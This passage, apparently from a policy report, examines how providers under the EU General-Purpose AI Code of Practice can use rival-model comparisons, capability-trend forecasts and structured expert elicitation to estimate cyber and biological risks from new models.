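2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
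3. The signatory knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the signatory must allow a wide enough safety margin. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the work it had skipped.

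The status, as Samwald and colleagues designed it, mainly reduces outside scrutiny. The provider of a qualifying model does not have to get evaluations from independent outside experts, give such experts free access for monitoring after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to update the report every six months. The provider must still gather external evidence, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model qualifies.

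The provider in the cyber case could not claim the status for cyber offence by comparing the new model with its predecessor, because the new model is clearly better at hacking. A comparison with a rival's model would usually be even harder. The provider is unlikely to know the details of a closed model's design and safeguards. For an open-weight model, it has the parameters but may lack other details. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Developers that haven't signed the Code also may not have sent the AI Office a Model Report. Older open models avoid that problem because of their release date, but a new frontier model would almost certainly outscore them.

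The third condition for a reference model also rules out many of the models that providers might cite in a marginal-risk argument. The Code does not let a provider treat its model as safe merely because a competitor's model is equally dangerous. For example, CAISI found that, in ten test tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop attacks. This result makes the model relevant to p₀, but also gives reasonable grounds to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

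The exemption from the security measures in Commitment 6 is different because it depends only on whether anyone can download a more capable model. If they can, thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker one. The text does not explain how to treat a model that is weaker overall than the downloadable one but stronger at hacking. A cautious provider would keep protecting such a model, since stealing it could still give attackers new capabilities.

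### The case for marginal risk

An estimate of a release's consequences has to consider what would happen without it. With the original invented numbers, attributing every successful attack to the release would double its apparent effect. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but still consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general and easier to estimate than total risk.

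Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Filters that block attack code may keep a hospital's security staff from using it to test their own systems. If every attacker already has an equally good tool, strict filters could hurt defenders without stopping any attackers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

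### Where the argument breaks down

Marginal reasoning works best for deliberate misuse, where one tool can replace another, and less well for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms its own users as well. A second model also adds to the risk from loss of control. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, their combined chance is about 2%.

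Even for misuse, small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time with the best available tool. Ten developers then release models one after another, each raising that rate by one percentage point over the best tool already available. Every developer can truthfully report one extra successful attack per 100 attempts and call it negligible, but together they have raised the rate to 20%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum about "risk creep".

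A fixed baseline makes the accumulation visible, because the tenth developer would have to report ten percentage points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one in one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which compares the model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline does not show how much the latest release changes, so a provider should give both figures.

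Providers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. If two companies are about to release equally capable models without safeguards, each can argue that attackers could simply use the other's model, so its own release adds no risk. Each calculation is correct if the other company goes ahead, yet the two releases together raise attackers' success rate from 10% to 20%. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who becomes ill after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, but some courts would hold all five liable. One remedy is to exclude from p₀ any model whose developer relied on the provider's own conduct to justify its release or weak safeguards. If the provider doesn't know the developer's reasons, it could calculate the risk with and without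 that model.

A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. By contrast, comparing an AI model with its least protected rival lets the most careless developer set the standard for everyone.

A provider should therefore include p₀ in its risk estimate but require much stronger evidence before using it to justify weaker safeguards. The provider would need to show how capable the rival model is, that its safeguards are weaker, and why attackers would switch to it. Companies find it difficult to assess capabilities and safeguards even for their own models.

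### Clauses that respond to competitors

Several developers have reserved the right to consider competitors when setting their safeguards. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this idea in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025.

OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is the most detailed. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

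Requiring a company to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's prevents the simplest circle, in which two companies keep lowering theirs in response to each other. If both followed this rule, only the one with stronger safeguards could lower them, and it would have to stop before reaching the other's level. But every company could still lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful developer.

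Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, so this wording may no longer reflect its position.

The other clauses are less direct. Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's February 2025 framework treats a risk as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this could let two equally dangerous models each avoid the critical label because the other exists. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, also from February 2025, measure a model's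 added capability against existing tools, and Microsoft's explicitly counts open-weight models among those tools.

Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether EU rules allow a company to weaken safety measures because of a competitor. The Code requires the risks "stemming from the model" to be acceptable, which leaves some room to compare them with what would happen without the model. But a clause in a company's own policy cannot replace the judgment of whether those risks are acceptable, and a signatory that relied on such a clause would have to justify the result in its Model Report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary under the Code, lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among its sources of evidence, but contains no clause on lowering safeguards in response to a rival.

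## Forecasts of capability and resource trends

A comparison with rival models shows what attackers can use today. But a new model may stay on the market for a year or more while its developer and competitors train stronger ones. Providers need forecasts to assess risk over that later period.

### Where the Code relies on forecasts

Trend forecasting is one of the optional methods in Measure 3.1, but other parts of the Code make some forecasting compulsory. Under Measure 1.1, a provider's Framework must estimate, for every risk that has tiers, when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Samwald and colleagues allow a time range or a probability distribution. Providers may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates they produce together, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

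A provider also reassesses its Framework at least every 12 months, taking into account how it expects to develop, sell and use its models over the following 12 months. The Model Report describes how the provider plans to develop the model further over the next six months. Recital (g), on precaution, also supports extrapolation at the risk identification stage.

Forecasts affect a provider's obligations most directly under Measure 4.2. If a provider can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by restricting the release or adding safeguards.

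### How extrapolation works

Forecasters first choose a measure that they can track across many models, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If the measure grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm rises in a straight line. They fit a line to the logarithms of past values, calculate the doubling time from its slope, and extend the line into the future. The forecast is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D),

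where h₀ is today's value, t is the number of months from now and D is the doubling time in months.

Suppose the new model in the cyber case succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 8 hours. If this "task horizon" doubles every 7 months, the provider's best model will reach about 26 hours in a year (8 × 2^(12/7)). If it doubles every 4 months, the best model will reach 64 hours (8 × 2^(12/4)).

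Both rates are plausible. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time for general software tasks at about 210 days (7 months) historically, 185 days (6 months) in 2024 and 135 days (4.5 months) in 2025.

If the provider's next risk tier starts at 40 hours, the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of it. Rearranging the formula gives the time until a model reaches the tier:

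t = D × log₂(40 / h₀).

This is 16 months at the slower rate and 9 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, the provider would cross the tier three months before its annual Framework assessment.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR (2026), in a note on its own modelling assumptions, describes the confidence intervals of its task horizons as often a factor of 2 in both directions. Applying that uncertainty to the 8-hour estimate widens the range considerably:

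| True horizon today | Months to 40 hours, doubling every 7 months | Months to 40 hours, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 23 | 13 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 9 |
| 16 hours | 9 | 5 |

The provider could reasonably report a range of 5 to 23 months, with 9 to 16 months most likely. The extremes are less likely because both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

### METR's task horizons

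METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR designed 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in total, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs.

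GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark has too few long tasks to separate the strongest models. None of its tasks takes a human more than 30 hours. The public chart that Nguyen and Fithian analysed ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

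The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable. Because of this ceiling, a provider that set a tier at 40 hours would have to build longer hacking tasks before it could tell whether a model had reached that tier.

The pace of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would change it.

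Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve could have another flat stretch at longer tasks, where horizons would rise quickly without much real improvement, or a steep one, where they would stall.

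### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks using item response theory, the method behind CAISI's scale. It covers more than software, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. For cyber offence, a provider should therefore extrapolate from hacking or software test scores where it can, rather than from the overall index.

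According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the preceding two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve to find which best describes such changes, ranging from steady growth to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and compared its predictions with the later data, then repeated the process, adding one observation to the fitted data each time. This tests how well each curve forecasts, which a close fit to past data does not show.

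On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

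The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train on the results. Many hacking tasks share this feature, since a program can check whether a break-in worked. The faster trend is therefore probably a better guide to cyber offence than to harmful manipulation.

An industry-wide trend may also fit a single company badly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an online thread begun in 2024, argues that the index sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models improved faster, while Anthropic's did not speed up similarly until late 2025. A provider estimating when it will reach its own next tier should start from the trend in its own models. It needs the industry trend to estimate p₀, the success rate of attackers who use other tools.

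### Algorithmic efficiency and computing power

Developers can improve models by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Thompson and Sevilla used more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly efficiency improved. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

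At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold, a developer could match its performance with about an eighth as many operations. The newer model would fall below the threshold. More companies could then afford to train such a model, and if any of them released the weights, p₀ would rise.

The interval matters a great deal because errors in a halving time compound. Over two years, a halving time of 22 months cuts the computing requirement by a factor of about 2, while one of 2 months cuts it by a factor of about 4,000. The data also end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Shortages of data or electricity, two other subjects that the Code suggests for forecasts, could slow progress.

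### From a benchmark trend to successful attacks

A longer task horizon does not increase the number of successful attacks in proportion. METR's method uses a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / L),

where p is the chance of success, h is the model's horizon, L is the time the task takes a human and β is the steepness of the curve. Suppose that breaking into a hospital network takes an expert 40 hours and that β is 0.6, which is an invented value. A model with an 8-hour horizon then succeeds about 20% of the time, the same p₁ as in the original cyber example. With a horizon of 26 hours, the success rate rises to 41%, and with 64 hours to 60%.

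If attackers' other tools improve at the same pace, p₀ rises from 10% to 24% or 40%. For every 100 attempts, the results would be:

| | Successful attacks with the provider's best model | Of which added by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 10 |
| In a year, doubling every 7 months | 41 | 17 |
| In a year, doubling every 4 months | 60 | 20 |

At the faster rate, successful attacks triple while the provider's own contribution only doubles. A provider that forecast its own progress but kept p₀ at today's level would overestimate its contribution as 50 attacks instead of 20. A provider that looked only at its own contribution would miss most of the increase in danger to hospitals.

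The weakest part of this calculation is the step from test tasks to real work. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

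These findings suggest that benchmark trends overstate what models can do in practice, but they may overstate it less for crime than for office work. In another note, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time. An attacker who can easily retry can use a tool that usually fails, and does not need tidy code. But a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and a test on a practice network without active defences would not capture this.

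### How past forecasts have turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest task horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure because progress might have sped up. By 5 March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered the forecast much too conservative.

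Others have overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025 as companies expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. Progress in 2025 was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's review of cyber benchmarks. A provider that had relied on that trend to schedule its safeguards against rival models would have introduced them too late.

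*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated task horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, was off by factors of 111 and 114. Part of the difference probably arises because everyday research is messier than benchmark tasks. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using horizons as a direct measure of real work than against the benchmark's growth rate.

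This record is too short to give a reliable error rate, and it concerns capabilities, not harms. Providers can improve the record by writing down their forecasts before the results arrive. In April, for example, Donahue (2026) predicted a 16-hour horizon for Mythos in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, before METR had tested the model. The prediction was based on the relationship between general capability scores and task horizons, which was very close for 14 earlier reasoning models (R² = 0.977). That fit describes models METR had already tested, so the provider would still need to check how well the method predicts new ones.

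### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, examines these figures.

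From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026, it fell 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, loss fell by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A linear forecast made in January 2026 would have greatly underestimated the later decline, despite being based on almost four years of steady data.

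OpenAI could follow the change as it measured each model, but outsiders had to wait about nine months for the data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December.

Some outsiders might have expected a jump. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that public information largely explains the break. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This is plausible, but connecting such clues afterwards is much easier than using them to predict the size of a jump. If the explanation is correct, the steep new line partly reflects OpenAI catching up,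 and extending it for several years could be as misleading as extending the old one.

It is also unclear how much the break changed what models can do. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output to work through a problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A provider should therefore treat a sudden fall in loss as a reason to test for dangerous abilities earlier, not as a measurement of them.

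Outside assessors may learn more than they can share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Under the Code, the AI Office can learn of such changes from Model Reports. Measure 7.5 requires these reports to cover material changes in the risk landscape, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities. Other providers do not receive the reports, so their forecasts may still be based on an outdated trend.

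### Whether extrapolation is too unreliable for regulation

Critics of extrapolation could point out that trends break without warning, that the best-known benchmark has run short of difficult tasks, and that nobody has shown that a given rise in a score leads to a given amount of harm. A provider that delayed a useful model because of an extrapolated trend might harm hospitals and other users to prevent a danger that never appears. Forecasters also have some freedom to choose the measure, the starting date and the curve, so a company could pick the combination that suits its plans.

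But a provider that declines to forecast still has to decide how long its assessment will remain valid. If it assumes that nothing will change, it is using the same formula with an infinite doubling time, and the 8-hour horizon will still be 8 hours in a year. If the true doubling time is 4 months, a one-year forecast based on 7 months is too low by a factor of 2.4, while one that assumes no change is too low by a factor of 8.

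More generally, extrapolating with a doubling time of D is more accurate, measured in doublings, than assuming no change whenever the true doubling time is less than 2D. A provider that assumed 7 months would therefore do better unless horizons took more than 14 months to double. The longest doubling time above is about 7 months. Progress could slow by more than half in future, but a provider that expects this should have to explain why.

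The reply is convincing for capabilities but weaker for harms, since the number of attackers and the state of defences may follow no steady trend. Forecasts are therefore better for deciding when to test again and how much room for error to leave than for judging, without other evidence, whether a model is safe. Providers can partly remedy selective forecasting by publishing results for several measures and starting dates and explaining any large differences between them.

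### Setting the safety margin and the date of reassessment

The industry trend describes successive models and does not apply directly to a single model after release. A model with fixed weights will not double its task horizon every few months, but users may improve its performance with better tools or more computing power. The Code's safety margin has to allow for such improvements and for errors in the assessment.

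Suppose the provider expects better tools to lengthen the new model's horizon by half before the next assessment, and its measurement could be too low by a factor of 2. A model measured at 8 hours could then have a horizon of 24 hours (8 × 1.5 × 2), which is below the 40-hour tier. A model measured at 15 hours could reach 45 hours, so the provider should treat it as having already reached the tier. With these figures, the same applies to any model measured above about 13 hours (40 ÷ 3).

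The margin must also account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If the provider's last four one-year forecasts were too low by factors of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the typical error was a factor of about 1.7 (the geometric mean). Correcting the 26-hour forecast by this factor raises it to 45 hours, which puts the provider's next model above the tier even at the slower rate of progress.

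The provider estimated that it would have a model above the tier in 5 to 23 months, so it should reassess within 5 months, the early end of that range, and have the safeguards for that tier ready by then. The Code's six-month and twelve-month intervals are upper limits, and a provider would have trouble defending a later date if its own forecast pointed to an earlier one.

The trend could break before the fixed reassessment date, so the provider should also name events that would bring the reassessment forward, such as a rival model that performs well above the forecast range or a sudden fall in the provider's own pretraining loss. It can list these events in the Model Report among the conditions that would undermine its justification, and must then update the report if one occurs. Pretraining loss is particularly useful because the provider can measure it before the model is finished, while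 there is still time to prepare new tests and safeguards.

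## Expert panels, interviews and consultation of affected people

A provider cannot extrapolate from benchmark scores how many criminals will attack hospitals next year or how much damage they will do, so it has to ask people who know the field. Measure 3.1 lists "expert interviews and/or panels" but does not require the experts to be independent, although the glossary defines "independent external" and Appendix 3.5 generally requires such evaluators for model evaluations. A provider could therefore interview only its own paid advisers and still have used a method listed in Measure 3.1.

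### What independence would require

Samwald and colleagues define an independent external person as someone who has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. This can reasonably be read to allow modest payment. A professor who receives €2,000 for two days' work risks little income by reaching conclusions the signatory dislikes. A consultancy that earns half its income from the signatory would not be independent, because it could lose that income by doing the same.

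The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) states that the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The system is for people who test models, but a provider could apply similar criteria to an expert panel.

Even unpaid researchers can become dependent on a company for access, because those who hope to try its next model early have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Confidentiality terms are another problem. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. This does not show that OpenAI changed any conclusion, but readers cannot check whether the staff removed anything. Experts consulted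 under Measure 3.1 can often avoid such terms, because they do not need to see an unreleased model to answer questions about criminals and hospitals.

The provider also influences the result through its choice of questions. If it asks a panel only whether its filters are well designed, it may never hear that attackers rarely use the route those filters block. Panel members should be able to add questions, and the provider should keep the full list of questions.

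Paid advice is still useful, especially on facts that others can check. For example, a former hospital security manager knows how long staff take to install updates, regardless of who pays for the interview. Paid advisers can also spend weeks on a problem and study confidential test results. Their independence matters most when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, because nobody can easily check that judgment and the provider has a financial interest in it.

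### Structured elicitation step by step

Interviews are a good way to discover how an attack might unfold, but an informal conversation is a poor way to get numbers. *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), written for the EU's food safety authority, warns that unaided expert judgment of the quantities used in risk models is often biased, particularly about uncertainty. Structured elicitation tries to reduce these errors by fixing the procedure in advance. In the cyber case, it could work as follows:

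1. **Selecting experts.** The provider recruits people with different knowledge, such as hospital security staff, police investigators, ransomware negotiators and AI testers.
2. **Framing questions.** "Is the threat to hospitals serious?" has no checkable answer. "How many EU hospitals will publicly report a ransomware attack that interrupted patient care in 2027?" does.
3. **Private estimates.** Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, so that the most senior person does not set the number for everyone.
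4. **Discussion.** The experts see one another's estimates and reasons. A facilitator asks about the largest differences, which may come from different evidence or from different readings of the question.
5. **Revision.** Each expert gives a second private estimate, without having to agree with the group.
6. **Pooling.** An analyst combines the estimates by a rule chosen beforehand and keeps the individual answers and reasons.

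Reputation is a poor basis for selecting experts. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) notes that age, experience and the opinion of peers rarely identify the person who will outperform the group. It also reports that groups of 5 to 12 people typically improve on individual judgments, and that adding more people brings progressively smaller improvements.

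Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. One remedy is to ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate and the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth. Suppose an expert gives a range of 20 to 80 hospitals, a best estimate of 40 and a confidence of 60%. An analyst who wants a 90% range can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 10 to 100 hospitals. This is only an approximation, but it lets analysts compare answers given at different confidence levels.

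### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the core principles of the Delphi method are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") adds open discussion between two private rounds. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
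|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written feedback | Facilitated discussion | Little or none needed |
| Usual form of answer | Varies | Low, high and best estimates, with confidence | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
| Usual pooling | Median or mean | Equal weights | Weights based on performance |
| Main assumption | Feedback improves estimates without group pressure | Discussion clears up misunderstandings without making everyone think alike | Skill on test questions carries over to the real ones |

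The classical model usually needs 10 to 15 calibration questions, whose answers the analyst can obtain but the experts do not know. It scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. Calibration, also called statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's percentiles match the true answers. With ten questions, about one true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges. If five fall outside, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 sets of ten questions. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert who answers "between zero and a million" every time will rarely be wrong but will get little credit. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight.

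### Whether performance weighting helps

The best evidence comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which analyses 49 studies involving 530 experts. For each study, it calculates experts' weights from their answers to 80% of the calibration questions and tests those weights on the rest. Performance weighting got a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be less than two in ten million. The performance-weighted estimates were slightly less well calibrated, but their ranges were considerably narrower.

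Cooke and his colleagues also compared single-number predictions. When they averaged the experts' middle estimates, the errors were typically 1.65 times as large as with one form of performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as when they combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full ranges, which any provider can do without calibration questions.

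Cooke invented the method, so independent tests are valuable. Hemming and colleagues applied it to thirteen questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found that it could improve the results of the IDEA protocol but was not guaranteed to. The method also takes a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

Good calibration questions are hard to write for AI risk. A provider could ask the experts to predict incident figures that a national agency will publish next month, or the result of an unpublished test. But an expert who predicts next month's ransomware figures well may have no special insight into an attack that has never happened. Performance weighting is therefore easier to defend for N, the number of attack attempts, than for the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

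### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that criminals will use AI to disrupt more than 100 European hospitals in the year after release. They answer 1%, 5% and 40%. The arithmetic mean is about 15%.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is about 0.071, which converts back to a probability of 0.071 / 1.071, or about 7%.

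The table also includes the median and an invented set of performance weights (20%, 70% and 10%), and shows what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Pooling rule | Estimates of 1%, 5%, 40% | Lowest becomes 0.01% | Highest becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.3% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 1.5% | 14.4% |
| Median | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Performance-weighted mean | 7.7% | 7.5% | 12.7% |

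The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the provider thinks one of the experts understands the situation correctly but doesn't know which. It protects against ignoring a lone expert who has noticed a real danger, but it lets one careless high estimate dominate the result.

The geometric mean of odds treats the experts' judgments as equally reliable estimates of the same underlying odds, each equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. If new evidence triples every expert's odds, the pooled odds triple too, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. However, one expert who is far too confident that nothing will happen can pull the pooled odds close to zero.

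Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median, which helps if they are mistakes but hurts if one of them is right. The weighted mean is useful only if experts' past performance predicts their skill on this question.

A provider with a 10% limit for acceptable risk would pass under three of these rules and fail under the arithmetic mean. Providers should therefore choose the rule before seeing the estimates, and report the individual estimates alongside the pooled one. For a severe risk, the arithmetic mean is a reasonable starting point, because expected harm depends heavily on the possibility that the most worried expert is right.

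Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can give a misleading result. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues recommend combining the full probability distributions instead. In an exercise they describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, while the median of the combined distributions was close to the true figure of 200, with or without performance weights.

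### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts on one of the Code's four specified risks. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

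The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. Participants then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability. If AI matched the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

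Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Testing by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A provider that assumed the capability had not yet arrived would have used the 0.3% figure, although the same experts gave an estimate five times higher for a world where the capability existed. Providers should therefore regularly test whether the condition behind a forecast has been met.

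A conditional forecast reflects both the effect of a capability and what forecasters infer from it about the wider world. Participants may have imagined that a model able to pass the test would also be much better at everything else, so their forecast does not mean that the risk rose to 1.5% when o3 appeared.

Forecasters in a later survey made the opposite error. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks. The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists did worst, expecting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters came closest with 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so this ranking is tentative, but it suggests that knowing a laboratory well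 doesn't ensure accurate predictions of how novices will do in it.

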